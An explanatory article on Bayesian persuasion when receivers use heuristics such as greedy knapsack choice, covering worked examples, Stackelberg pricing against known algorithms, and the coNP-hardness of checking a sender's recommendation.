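# Persuading receivers who cannot compute their best choice

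## Persuasion, choice and computational hardness

In economics, persuasion means influencing someone's choice by controlling what they learn, without paying them or changing what the options are worth to them. A sender has information and wants a receiver to make a particular choice. The receiver hears what the sender reveals and then chooses. Lobbyists who fund studies and sellers who offer free trials are both senders. The standard model, Bayesian persuasion, comes from the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

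In their model, the receiver works out what to believe given the message, then picks the best option given that belief. Picking is trivial when there are two options. It is harder when each option is a portfolio of investments or a delivery route, because the number of options grows exponentially with the number of investments or stops. For many such choices, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best option, so the receiver falls back on a shortcut, and much of what the standard model implies about persuasion needs re-examining.

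### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the model with a courtroom example. A defendant is guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor and judge both initially believe the probability of guilt is 0.3. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for convicting the guilty or acquitting the innocent, and 0 otherwise. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the investigation (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

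If the prosecutor learns nothing, the judge acquits everybody, since each defendant is more likely to be innocent than guilty. If he runs an investigation that always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. He can get more convictions with a deliberately less accurate investigation that produces the message "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the message then comes up for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent, so a judge who hears it should put the chance of guilt at 0.5. At 0.5 she is indifferent between the verdicts, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. This assumption matters little, because she would strictly prefer to convict if the message came up for slightly fewer innocent defendants. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that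 only 30% are guilty and knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation.

| Investigation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best | 60 | 70 |

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60 percent, because Bayes' rule requires the judge's beliefs, averaged over the messages, to equal her starting belief: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. She convicts only if her belief is at least 0.5, so the rate is at most 0.3/0.5. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other constraint, and that every spread of beliefs with the required average can be produced by some investigation. This gives a general way to find the sender's maximum from a plot of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The maximum is the height, at the starting belief, of the lowest concave curve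 that never dips below the plot. In the courtroom, the plot is a step from 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, the curve rises in a straight line to the top of the step, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6.

### The terms of the model

The state of the world is what the receiver cares about but does not know, such as whether a defendant is guilty. The prior is the belief both parties hold before any message. A signalling scheme sets the probability of sending each message in each state. The prosecutor's scheme, for example, sends "guilty" with probability 1 if the defendant is guilty and 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. The posterior is the receiver's belief after she hears the message and applies Bayes' rule. She multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of that message in that state, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A best response is an option with the highest expected value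 to her under the posterior.

Commitment means that the sender announces the scheme in advance and cannot depart from it once he sees the result. Without it, a prosecutor facing an innocent defendant would be tempted to send "guilty" every time, and a judge who foresaw this would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this strong assumption with cases where something holds the sender to his scheme. In *Brady v. Maryland*, for instance, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and major journals consider clinical trial results only if the researchers registered the trial publicly before enrolling anyone. They also show that a sender facing a best-responding receiver never gains more without commitment than with it, so their results give an upper bound on what senders with weaker commitment can gain.

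The assumption about the receiver is at least as demanding. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, point out that a best-responding receiver must have an accurate prior, know the scheme, apply Bayes' rule correctly and know her own utility function exactly. She must also be able to find the best option available, which is easy for a judge choosing between two verdicts.

### Why a recommendation is enough

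In the standard model, the sender loses nothing by restricting himself to messages of the form "take option A", with at most one message per option. If the receiver picks the same option after two different messages, the sender can merge them into one. After each of the old messages, the option was at least as good for her as any alternative. Expected value is an average over states, so the option's advantage over any alternative after the merged message is a weighted average of its two earlier advantages and cannot be negative. She still picks the option, and the sender's payoff is unchanged. Repeated merging leaves one message for each option she ever picks, and that message can simply name the option. A recommendation is persuasive when the option it names is a best response for a receiver who has heard it.

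Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, give an example with a financial adviser and an investor choosing between two stocks. Each stock is equally likely to be a dud, a steady performer or a volatile one. The investor cares about short-term returns, which are 0 for a dud, slightly more than 1 for a steady stock and 2 for a volatile one. The adviser cares about long-term returns, which only steady stocks have. The investor ends up with a steady stock a third of the time whether the adviser reveals everything or nothing. The adviser's best scheme is to recommend the steady stock when there is exactly one, and otherwise to recommend a stock at random. The investor benefits from following this advice because the recommended stock has a slightly higher expected short-term return than the other, and now ends up with a steady stock 5/9 of the time.

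Because recommendations suffice, Dughmi and Xu can write the sender's problem as a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the probabilities of recommending each option in each state. For every ordered pair of options, an obedience constraint requires that the receiver not expect more from the second option when the sender recommends the first. Two stocks therefore give two constraints. A receiver choosing a subset of 30 items has over a billion options, and each one, when recommended, must seem at least as good as all the others.

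The merging argument also requires the receiver to choose optimally at every belief. A receiver who uses a shortcut may choose the same portfolio after either of two messages but a different one when the two messages are merged. If this happens, recommendations no longer suffice.

### Why information cannot hurt a receiver who optimises

The judge in the table gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, but she also loses nothing, which follows from a general result. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that if one source of information is a noisy version of another, every Bayesian decision-maker weakly prefers the cleaner source, whatever her prior and payoffs. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states the result as an equivalence, meaning that if every such decision-maker prefers one source, the other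 must be a noisy version of it. Sending no message is equivalent to a noisy version of any signalling scheme, so on average any scheme leaves the receiver at least as well off as no message.

The reason is that her payoff is convex in her belief. The expected value of each option is a straight line in her belief, and she always takes the highest line, so her payoff follows the upper edge of these lines, which bends upwards. Whitmeyer (2023) makes the same argument in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, where the value function is convex and so information has positive value. A message spreads her beliefs out around the prior, and because the value function is convex, this can raise her average payoff but never lower it.

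All of this depends on the receiver choosing optimally at each posterior. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, consider instead a fixed rule that turns beliefs into actions. They prove that more information never hurts if and only if the expected loss under the rule is concave in the posterior. Best responding always meets this condition, but some very natural rules for choosing combinations do not.

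### The knapsack problem and the greedy rule

The simplest hard choice of this kind is the knapsack problem. Given a budget and a list of items, each with a cost and a value, the task is to find the affordable set with the highest total value. Thirty items have about a billion subsets, and sixty have about a billion billion. A receiver who is unsure what the items are worth has the same problem with expected values, so she has a new knapsack problem whenever a message changes her beliefs.

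Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The class NP contains those for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. "Is there an affordable set worth at least 500?" belongs to NP, because checking a given set only takes adding up its costs and values. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it exactly would yield one for every problem in NP. One can prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate any instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, in polynomial time and without changing the answer. Knapsack was among the 21 problems that Richard Karp classified this way in 1972.

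A receiver facing an NP-hard problem can still use a heuristic, a fast rule that may not find the best option. The obvious heuristic for the knapsack problem is the greedy rule, which ranks the items by value per unit of cost, goes down the list, and takes each one that still fits. This rule can do very badly, and accurate information can make it do worse. Suppose a shopper has $10. A large item costs $10 and is worth 20 to her. A small one costs $1 and is equally likely to be worth 3 or nothing. With only this information, she expects 1.5 per dollar from the small item and 2 from the large one, so she buys the large one and gets 20. Now suppose somebody truthfully tells her what the small item is worth. If it is worth nothing, she still gets 20. If it is worth 3, she ranks it first, buys it, and can no longer afford the large item, so she gets only 3. Her average falls from 20 to 11.5, even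 though the information was free and she understood it perfectly. A best-responding shopper would have bought the large item in every case.

An approximation guarantee, which is a proven bound on how far a method can fall short of the best value on any instance, limits such damage. The plain greedy rule has no such guarantee for knapsack, but it gains one if the shopper compares the greedy set with the single most valuable item and takes the better of the two. Pferschy and Thielen, in the encyclopedic survey *Operational Research* (2023), give the guarantee for this extended greedy rule as one half. Suppose the shopper goes down the ranked list to the first item that does not fit. That item and the ones already taken are together worth at least as much as the best affordable set, so either that item or the ones already taken must be worth at least half as much as that set. The guarantee also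 limits the harm that information can do, because after any message the shopper gets at least half of the best available value, and by Blackwell's theorem that best value is on average no lower than before.

Better methods for knapsack guarantee a value within any chosen fraction ε of the best, in time polynomial in the number of items n and in 1/ε. According to *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time* (2025), the fastest of them take time roughly proportional to n + 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. A receiver with a computer therefore need not give up much value on a knapsack problem. But for some other NP-hard problems, theorists have proved that no fast method can come close to the best value unless P = NP.

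A guarantee describes a method over all instances, while the related term "approximate best response" describes a single choice. Chen and Lin use it for an option whose expected value is within a stated margin of the best. Many very different options can fall within that margin, and the sender may care a great deal which one the receiver takes.

### Worst cases and an unproved conjecture

NP-hardness concerns worst cases, so it doesn't settle whether a particular shopper's problem is hard. Pferschy and Thielen note that some instances of realistic size can be solved in reasonable time. Knapsack is also one of the milder NP-hard problems. If the budget is a modest whole number, a computer can find the exact answer by filling in a table with one entry for each combination of item and whole-dollar amount, which is 30,000 entries for 30 items and $1,000. The problem is hard only when the numbers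 are long, because each extra digit in the budget makes the table about ten times larger. No such method exists for strongly NP-hard problems unless P = NP.

The hardness also depends on P differing from NP, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. If the two were equal, every problem in NP, including knapsack, would have a polynomial-time solution. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, which many experts had seen as a stepping stone. Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation* reported on 3 December that P versus NP was still open. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), adds that the formal answer might not match what is feasible in practice. P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow ever to use, or the classes might differ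 while existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

A hardness theorem alone is weak evidence that real receivers choose badly; showing that requires experiments and market data. But worst cases matter more in persuasion than elsewhere, because the sender's message shapes the receiver's beliefs and therefore the problem she has to solve. A shopper who sees random lists may rarely get one that is hard to choose from, but she has less reason to count on that when an interested party supplies the lists.

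### Three difficulties that are easy to confuse

A receiver can make mistakes when updating her beliefs. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the correct posterior and then chooses optimally given that belief.

Designing the scheme can also be hard, though for the sender rather than the receiver. Dughmi and Xu prove that when the options have independent but differently distributed payoffs, computing the most a sender can achieve is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP.

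Combinatorial choice creates a separate difficulty, which is choosing well even with correct beliefs. The shopper with $10 faces only this difficulty. Her beliefs are correct after every message and nobody has lied to her, so her loss comes entirely from the rule she uses to fill the basket.

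## Theory: a sender who knows the receiver's shortcut

A shopper has a budget of 10 and can choose among three items. B and C each cost 5 and are worth 50 to her. A costs 6 and is worth 80 to her with probability 0.3 and 40 with probability 0.7. The sender wants her to buy A, and he chooses which test of its quality she sees.

A and B together cost 11, so she has to choose between A alone and B with C. B and C together are worth 100, and A is never worth more than 80. A receiver who always finds the best basket (an exact receiver) therefore buys B and C whatever she hears, and the sender gets nothing.

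Suppose she uses the greedy rule. B and C are each worth 10 per unit of cost. A costs 6, so it ties with them when its expected value is 60. With no message she expects 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40 = 52 from A, or about 8.7 per unit, so she buys B and C. If q is her probability that A is the good version, its expected value is 40 + 40q, which reaches 60 at q = 0.5. This is the prosecutor's problem again, with a starting belief of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, and the same scheme solves it. The test reports "good" whenever A is worth 80, and 3/7 of the time when A is worth 40. The probability of a "good" report is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and a shopper who updates correctly after hearing it sets q to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. If she breaks the tie in A's favour, she buys it, has 4 left, and can't afford B or C.

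So she buys A 60% of the time. She expects 60 on those occasions and gets 100 on the others, which averages 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 100 = 76. She would have had 100 if the sender had kept quiet, so she loses 24 by listening, whereas the judge was no worse off for hearing the prosecutor. Full honesty would also leave her worse off, because with probability 0.3 she would learn that A is worth 80, buy it and miss the 100, for an average of 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 100 = 94. Her beliefs are correct in both cases.

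### Which extra checks help

Comparing the greedy basket with the best single item doesn't change her choice here, because after a "good" report both are A, worth 60. She still gets at least half the best value, as guaranteed. If A cost 5.01 instead of 6, she would buy it at an expected value of 50.10, barely over half the best value.

Comparing the greedy basket with every affordable pair does help the receiver. She finds B and C, sees that they are worth 100, and buys them after every message. A rival who named B and C would save her the search. Each cell in the table gives the chance that she buys A, followed by her average payoff.

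| Receiver's method | No message | Full honesty | 3/7 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0%, 100 | 0%, 100 | 0%, 100 |
| Greedy | 0%, 100 | 30%, 94 | 60%, 76 |
| Greedy or best single item | 0%, 100 | 30%, 94 | 60%, 76 |
| Greedy or best pair | 0%, 100 | 0%, 100 | 0%, 100 |

Thirty items have only 435 pairs, so this check is quick, but it fails when the best basket holds three items. Suppose the shopper has a budget of 12 and can buy three items that each cost 4 and are worth 40. The sender's item costs 5 and has an expected value of 50. The greedy shopper buys the sender's item, adds one of the others and gets 90. No affordable pair beats that, although the three other items together are worth 120. She could fix this too by starting from each pair and adding items greedily, but that takes more work.

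The single-item check is even weaker when items have diminishing returns, so that each is worth less the more she already has. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β∗≈0.42944*, prove that the guarantee then falls from one half to about 0.429. In their worst cases, the optimal basket is again a pair of large items, but the greedy shopper buys many cheap filler items, which reduce the value of the large items and use up the budget until neither fits.

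These results depend on the items being indivisible. If the shopper could buy four-fifths of B with her last 4, a "good" report would lead her to a basket worth 60 + 40 = 100. The sender would still sell A 60% of the time, but this would not hurt her, and full honesty would raise her average to 0.3 × 120 + 0.7 × 100 = 106. Blackwell's theorem applies again because greedy choice is optimal when items can be split, a result that *Adversarial Knapsack for Sequential Competitive Resource Allocation* (2025) credits to an algorithm of Dantzig's.

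### Pricing against a published heuristic

Most existing theory about exploiting a known shortcut concerns prices. In a Stackelberg pricing game, a leader sets prices for his own items while competitors' prices stay fixed. A follower then buys a combination of items that meets her needs. Researchers usually assume that she finds the cheapest one. In *On Stackelberg Pricing with Computationally Bounded Customers* (first published in 2009), Briest, Gualà and colleagues assume instead that she uses a publicly known approximation algorithm, and that the leader sets his prices with that algorithm in mind. They consider this quite reasonable when the followers are software agents whose implementation details are known.

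The first case is the minimum-knapsack problem. The follower needs objects with a total weight of at least W and wants to spend as little as possible. She sorts the objects by price per unit of weight, lowest first, with the heavier object first in a tie, and adds them one at a time. Whenever an object brings the total to W or more, she records that basket, removes the object and continues. At the end she buys the cheapest basket on her list, which never costs more than twice the minimum.

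The leader can get close to that factor of two. In an instance adapted from one in the paper, W is 10 and a competitor sells an object of weight 10 for $10. The leader has nine objects of weight 1 and one of weight 10. He prices the small ones just under $1 each and the large one just under $10, with its price per unit between that of the small objects and the competitor's. The follower puts in the nine small objects, adds the leader's large one, and records a basket costing nearly $19. She then tries the competitor's object in place of the large one, but that basket costs slightly more, so she keeps the first. She pays the leader nearly $19 when the competitor's $10 object would have been enough. She never considers buying that object alone because she never takes the small ones out.

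Finding the leader's best prices is strongly NP-hard, but for any ε above zero, he can get within a factor of 2 + ε of the maximum revenue in polynomial time. He does this mainly by charging a single price per unit of weight for every object he offers and pricing the rest out of the market. If the best prices would sell at least k objects, some single rate earns at least (k − 1)/(2k) of the maximum revenue. The proof sets the rate at half the average rate that the best prices earn, then traces the follower's algorithm step by step. Competitors' objects below that rate that were too big to fit still don't fit, and the cheapest basket she records still holds at least all but the smallest of the leader's objects. When the best prices sell only a few objects, the leader can search a limited set of price combinations directly. Single rates can't guarantee more than half the maximum revenue in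 general. In the example above, they earn at most $10, while the best prices earn nearly $19.

In the second case, the follower buys points in a network so that every link has at least one purchased endpoint, which is the vertex-cover problem. She goes through the links in a fixed order. At each link, she raises a bid until the bids touching one of its endpoints add up to that endpoint's price. She then buys every point whose price has been met. The leader can simulate this procedure and price each of his points at exactly the total she will have bid on it. Briest and colleagues prove that this earns the maximum revenue in polynomial time. Charging one price for all his points can fall short of that maximum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of points.

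The problem changes if a link can have three endpoints, which makes it a form of set cover. The leader may then earn more by charging nothing for some points. In one example, charging 1 for a certain point leaves the leader with no revenue from two others, while charging 0 lets it earn 1 from each. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always choose the free points well enough to get within a factor of 919/918 of the best revenue. Yet the follower's guarantee weakens only from twice the minimum cost to three times, so a shortcut's quality is a poor guide to how easily somebody can exploit it.

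### A bank and its client

*On a Stackelberg Subset Sum Game* (Pferschy, Nicosia and Pacifici, 2018) motivates a similar game with the example of a bank that sells investments to a client. The client has a limited budget and limited computing power, so she uses the greedy rule. The bank can offer its own products at a reduced return and keep the difference.

In the model, an item's true value equals its size. Competitors offer 1 per unit of size on all their items, and the client takes the larger ones first. The bank has two useful options for each of its own items. It can offer slightly more than 1 per unit, so that the client takes the item first and the bank earns nothing. Or it can offer almost nothing, so that the client considers the item last and the bank earns nearly its full value if there is still room for it.

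One of the paper's examples has a capacity of 20. The bank's items have sizes 9, 8, 5 and 3, and the competitors' have sizes 12, 11, 10 and 4. The bank gains more by letting in one competitor's item than by following the obvious plan of shutting them all out. If it puts 9 and 8 at the front, the remaining 3 units are too few for any competitor's item, and the bank fills them with its own item of size 3, for a gain of 3. If it puts 8 and 3 at the front instead, 9 units remain. The items of size 12, 11 and 10 don't fit, so the client takes the 4, and the bank's item of size 5 fills the remaining space, for a gain of 5.

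The client ends up with 8 + 3 + 4 = 15 units of value. At the same posted returns, she could have had 20 by taking the bank's 8 and the competitor's 12. The bank offers a well-priced product so that a greedy client has no room left for the one that would go best with it. The sender's item A blocks C in much the same way, by taking the room the receiver needs for both B and C.

### From prices to messages

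Unlike a leader, who changes what the options are worth, a sender changes only what the receiver believes about them. A greedy receiver responds to both kinds of change in the same way, because she ranks items by expected value per unit of cost, and either a discount or good news can move an item up her list. Suppose the sender attached a cash gift of 8 to item A. Its expected value would rise from 52 to 60, and the receiver would buy it every time. She would then get 60 instead of 100, so the gift would leave her 40 worse off.

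A leader can offer any discount he is willing to pay for, however, while a sender pays nothing for good news but is limited by Bayes' rule. The rule holds A's average expected value at 52, so any message that raises it to 60 needs another that lowers it. If the sender makes a profit of m on each sale, the gift earns him m − 8 per shopper and the 3/7 scheme earns 0.6m, so he prefers the scheme unless m exceeds 20. Because a sender can't choose values freely, both the pricing algorithms and the hardness proofs would need new arguments to apply to persuasion. The way the follower loses money does carry over, since it depends only on the order in which she considers the items.

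Prices can also be messages. Rubinstein (1991), in *On Price Recognition and Computational Complexity in a Monopolistic Model*, studies a seller who knows whether a good is worth a high or a low amount and commits in advance to a pricing policy for each case. Some buyers can only apply rules with one cut-off, such as "buy if the price is below p", while others can handle two. The seller charges nearly the full value in each case, but when the good is worth little he occasionally charges an intermediate price that would be a bad deal. The more capable buyers accept the high and low prices and refuse the one in between. Buyers with one cut-off can't do this, so they accept only the low price. This benefits the seller, who can profitably supply only a limited number of units when the value is high. The simpler buyers lose little, since the high price they refuse would have left them almost no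 surplus. Unlike the greedy shopper, they know their own limits and choose the best rule available to them.

The greedy rule simplifies the sender's design problem in one respect. Each comparison between two items' expected values per unit of cost is linear in the receiver's belief. If she ranks the items in the same order after two different messages, she will keep that order when the sender merges the messages into one. Her basket depends only on the order, so the sender needs at most one message per ranking. When A is the only uncertain item in a list of 30, there are 30 possible rankings, one for each position A can take. The sender would have to solve the knapsack problem himself to predict what an exact receiver would do.

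### What the sender has to know

In the A, B, C example, the sender uses the budget, the costs, the values of B and C, and the fact that the receiver ranks by value per unit. A sender who knows less may be unable to guarantee himself a good result, as Briest and colleagues prove for pricing. Suppose the leader knows only the follower's approximation ratio, meaning how far above the minimum cost she might end up, and can query her algorithm with any prices he likes. In some instances, he still can't guarantee himself any fixed fraction of the best revenue.

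The proof uses a network with a hub joined to several outer points. The leader sets the price of one outer point, and every other point costs 1. The follower buys the hub, which covers all the links, and adds the leader's point only if its price is exactly x, a secret number no larger than, say, 0.1. She never spends more than 1.1, so she stays within 10% of the minimum. The leader would earn x if he knew it, but he has no chance of guessing it, and his queries don't help him because every price except x gets the same response.

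This follower is very odd, since she buys something useless at one particular price. Another of their results uses a realistic algorithm, the bidding procedure for vertex cover, and the leader knows everything except the order in which the follower goes through the links. In an example with four points in a row, the leader prices the third, the fourth costs 0.01 and the others cost 1. Depending on the order, the most she will pay for his point is either 1.01 or 0.01. In the worst case, he sells nothing if he charges 1.01, and misses out on a hundred times as much if he charges 0.01. But a leader who thought the two orders equally likely would charge 1.01 and expect to earn about half of it.

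*Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) has a comparable theorem for repeated games. The opponent has one of two possible payoff tables and uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning one that does about as well over time as the best fixed action would have. For any strategy the other player adopts, there is a no-regret algorithm that, for one of the two payoff tables, keeps that player's earnings well below what he could get by committing to a strategy against a best-responding opponent. Here too, the proof picks the opponent's algorithm after the player's strategy, so the result describes a worst case rather than a typical opponent.

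A sender who faces a greedy receiver is in a much better position. Moving A up her list never makes her drop it, so there is a threshold value above which she buys it. A sender with repeated access to her can find that threshold by trial. In the example it lies between 52 and 80, and five well-chosen trials would locate it to within 1. He can also leave a safety margin. If he aims for 60 and she needs 61, he sells nothing. If he aims for 62, he must raise her belief to 0.55, and he still sells A about 55% of the time (0.3/0.55). Full honesty sells it 30% of the time but doesn't require him to know the threshold.

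### Secrecy and randomisation

The negative results suggest that a receiver could protect herself by keeping her method secret. (This differs from hiding a quality test from the seller, which conceals what she knows about an item rather than how she chooses.) Secrecy works best when a wrong guess would badly hurt the sender. Zare, Prokopyev and Sauré give an example in *On Bilevel Optimization with Inexact Follower*. A leader wrongly assumes that the follower optimizes exactly, and expects a cost of 2. The follower is greedy, so the leader's cost is 2M + 1, where M can be any large number. If he had known the follower's method, he could have kept the cost to M.

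They also study a leader who knows that the follower uses one of a few methods but not which. In their main example, she may solve her problem exactly, choose greedily by value per unit of weight, or choose greedily by weight alone. If he knew the method, he could hold his costs to 1, 2 or 15 respectively. Without knowing it, he can guarantee only that they won't exceed 15.5. If he knows that the three methods have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, his lowest possible expected cost is 13.7. Learning the method in advance would reduce that by 5.5, to 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.2.

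The sender of item A does not have this problem. His scheme earns nothing from an exact receiver, but neither does any other scheme, so he may as well assume that she is greedy. Hiding her shortcut helps her only when different shortcuts call for different messages. Suppose she might instead take the most valuable item first, whatever it costs. A's expected value of 52 puts it ahead of B and C, so a sender who knew she used this rule would say nothing, sell A every time and leave her with 52. If he thinks this rule and the greedy rule are equally likely, saying nothing sells A half the time, while the 3/7 scheme sells it 60% of the time under either rule. No scheme does better, because his chance of a sale is never more than twice her belief that A is good, and that belief averages 0.3. If he knew her rule each time, his sales would average 80%. His uncertainty raises her average payoff from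 64 to 76 if he uses the 3/7 scheme, which only matches what the greedy rule alone would have given her.

Randomising on purpose has similar effects. Briest and colleagues note that the leader also has no finite guarantee when the follower can pick her algorithm from a known set after seeing the prices. But the effect depends on what she randomises over. A shopper who tosses a coin between greedy and exact choice halves the sender's sales to 30% and raises her own average to 88, but all of her gain comes from the times she chooses exactly. If she is able to do that half the time, she might well do it every time.

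The receiver's method also usually becomes harder to keep secret over time. If she buys A even once, the sender can infer that she isn't exact. *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue* (2024) studies repeated persuasion, in which the sender learns about the receiver from round to round. A receiver who makes the same kind of choice thousands of times, or who runs software that the sender can also run, shouldn't expect her method to stay secret.

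### Hardness as protection

If exploiting a shortcut is NP-hard, the receiver might be safe because the sender can't work out how to do it. Pferschy and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method guarantees the bank any constant fraction of its best gain. In their proof the competitors have one item of size M + 1, the bank has one of size M and many small ones, and the capacity is M + b. If some of the small items add up to exactly b, the bank can put them at the front. This leaves M units of space, which is one too few for the competitors' item but enough for the bank's large one, and the bank gains M. If no such set exists, the bank gains less than b, and M can be any number of times larger than b. Deciding whether such a set exists is known to be NP-hard.

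This gives little protection in practice. The same paper gives an exact method whose running time grows as nc², for n items and a capacity of c. With 30 items and a capacity of 1,000, that is about 30 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. As with the ordinary knapsack problem, the difficulty appears only when the numbers have many digits. The sender of item A needed only a few lines of arithmetic.

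Small changes to the shortcut can also make the sender's problem easy. *A Stackelberg knapsack game with weight control* (Pferschy, Nicosia and Pacifici, 2019) lets the leader alter his items' weights and compares several followers. Finding even a constant fraction of the leader's best payoff is NP-hard against a greedy follower. But if the follower is truncated greedy, meaning he stops at the first item that doesn't fit, the leader's best choice is easy to compute.

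The leader's pricing problem is harder when the follower is exact than when she is greedy. Grüne, Henke and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Stackelberg Pricing Games* that pricing against exact followers is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, for knapsack and more than 50 other problems. This class covers questions of the form "is there a price list such that, for every possible reply, some easily checked condition holds?", and theorists expect it to be harder than NP. Under standard assumptions, nobody can write such a problem as an integer program of reasonable size. But for several greedy followers, Pferschy, Nicosia and colleagues (2021) give an integer program in *On the Stackelberg knapsack game*, along with faster algorithms for some cases. Greedy followers are easier to price against because the leader can find out what a price list earns by sorting the follower's list and running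 down it, whereas with an exact follower he has to solve her knapsack problem for every price list he tries.

Voting researchers have debated a similar argument. Computing how to manipulate an election is NP-hard under several voting rules, and *AI's War on Manipulation* (Faliszewski and Procaccia, 2010) surveys how far this protects elections. The argument has the same weakness in both fields, because an NP-hard problem can still be easy to solve in most cases.

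### Choosing a rule that is harder to exploit

A receiver who can't optimise can still choose among shortcuts, and in repeated games her choice can greatly affect how much an opponent earns. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the amount a player can earn by committing to one strategy against an opponent who best-responds. Many learning algorithms are mean-based, meaning roughly that they favour the action with the best record so far. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) describes a game with a Stackelberg value of 0 in which a player who anticipates a mean-based learner earns about 1 per round by changing strategy partway through. According to *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), a learner can prevent this in standard games with a no-swap-regret algorithm, under which she would not have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one action with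 another. Her opponent then gets no more than the Stackelberg value, even if he knows her algorithm.

Knapsack choices have seen some progress of this kind too. *Packing a Knapsack with Items Owned by Strategic Agents* (2024) considers owners who may hide some of their items from whoever fills the knapsack. It gives a modified greedy rule that secures at least a third of the best value and under which no owner gains by hiding anything. The rule works even though it is public. The paper doesn't address a sender who hides no items but designs what the receiver learns about them. There are separate bounds on how much such a sender can gain when the receiver may take any nearly best option, and they don't depend on a particular rule.

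## Theory: recommendations the receiver cannot check

A receiver who can't find the best basket could take the one the sender recommends. In the standard model, the sender needs no messages other than recommendations, and the receiver can check that the recommended option is a best response. Obeying is harder to justify when the options are sets, because the receiver has to know that no other set is better. The sender also has to design a scheme in which this is true of every set he recommends.

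### The sender's program when options are sets

Fujii and Sakaue (2021), in *Algorithmic Bayesian persuasion with combinatorial actions*, write the sender's problem as a linear program with sets in place of single options. Each state θ has prior probability μ(θ). When the sender sees θ, he recommends the set S with probability φ(S | θ). If the receiver takes it, he gets s(S, θ) and she gets r(S, θ). He chooses the probabilities φ to

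maximise Σ μ(θ) φ(S | θ) s(S, θ), summed over all states θ and all allowed sets S,

subject to Σ μ(θ) φ(S | θ) [r(S, θ) − r(S′, θ)] ≥ 0, summed over θ, for every pair of allowed sets S and S′.

In each state, the probabilities must also add up to 1. The inequalities are the obedience constraints of the standard model. Dividing an inequality by the overall probability of recommending S turns its weights on the states into the receiver's posterior belief.

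An investor who picks 10 stocks out of 30 has about 30 million possible portfolios. The program therefore has about 900 trillion constraints, one for each ordered pair of portfolios. Even with only two states, it has 60 million unknowns.

### Ruling out every better set

A receiver who hears a recommendation S only has to check the constraints that involve S, but there is one for every other allowed set. For a knapsack problem, checking them all is as hard as solving the problem without the recommendation.

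A computer science lecture from MIT gives the standard proof that the knapsack problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and belongs to NP. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to exactly t. Each number becomes an item whose cost and value both equal that number, and the budget is t. A set of items within the budget is worth what it costs, so it can be worth t only if its numbers add up to t.

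Adding one item turns this into the problem of checking a recommendation. Suppose the new item costs t and is worth t − ½, and the sender recommends choosing only that item. It uses up the whole budget, so every other affordable set contains only original items and is worth a whole number no greater than t. The recommendation is therefore a best response unless some of the original numbers add up to exactly t.

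For example, a receiver has a budget of 20, and the sender recommends an item worth 19.5. The other items cost 3, 8, 10, 14 and 16, and each is worth what it costs. The best she can do with these is 3 + 16 = 19, so she should obey. If the third item cost 9 instead of 10, she could get 3 + 8 + 9 = 20 and should refuse. The recommended item is the same in both cases, so she can't tell them apart by looking at it.

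Checking a recommendation is thus coNP-hard. The class coNP contains the yes-or-no questions for which an algorithm can quickly verify a proof that the answer is "no". Here such a proof is a better basket, so anyone who finds one can easily show that the recommendation is bad. Showing that it is good means ruling out every alternative, although some problems have short proofs of optimality. The hardness again depends on long numbers. A receiver with a modest whole-number budget can check the recommendation by solving her problem exactly.

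Partial checks can leave the receiver worse off than no checks. Suppose the shopper from the A, B, C example tests a recommendation by trying to add an item or swap one item for another. The sender reveals nothing and recommends A, which she expects to be worth 52. She can't afford to add anything, and swapping A for B or C gives her only 50, so she accepts. She gets 52 every time, but would have gotten 100 if she had ignored the sender and used the greedy rule. Each comparison she skips removes a constraint from the sender's optimization problem, so his maximum payoff can rise but not fall.

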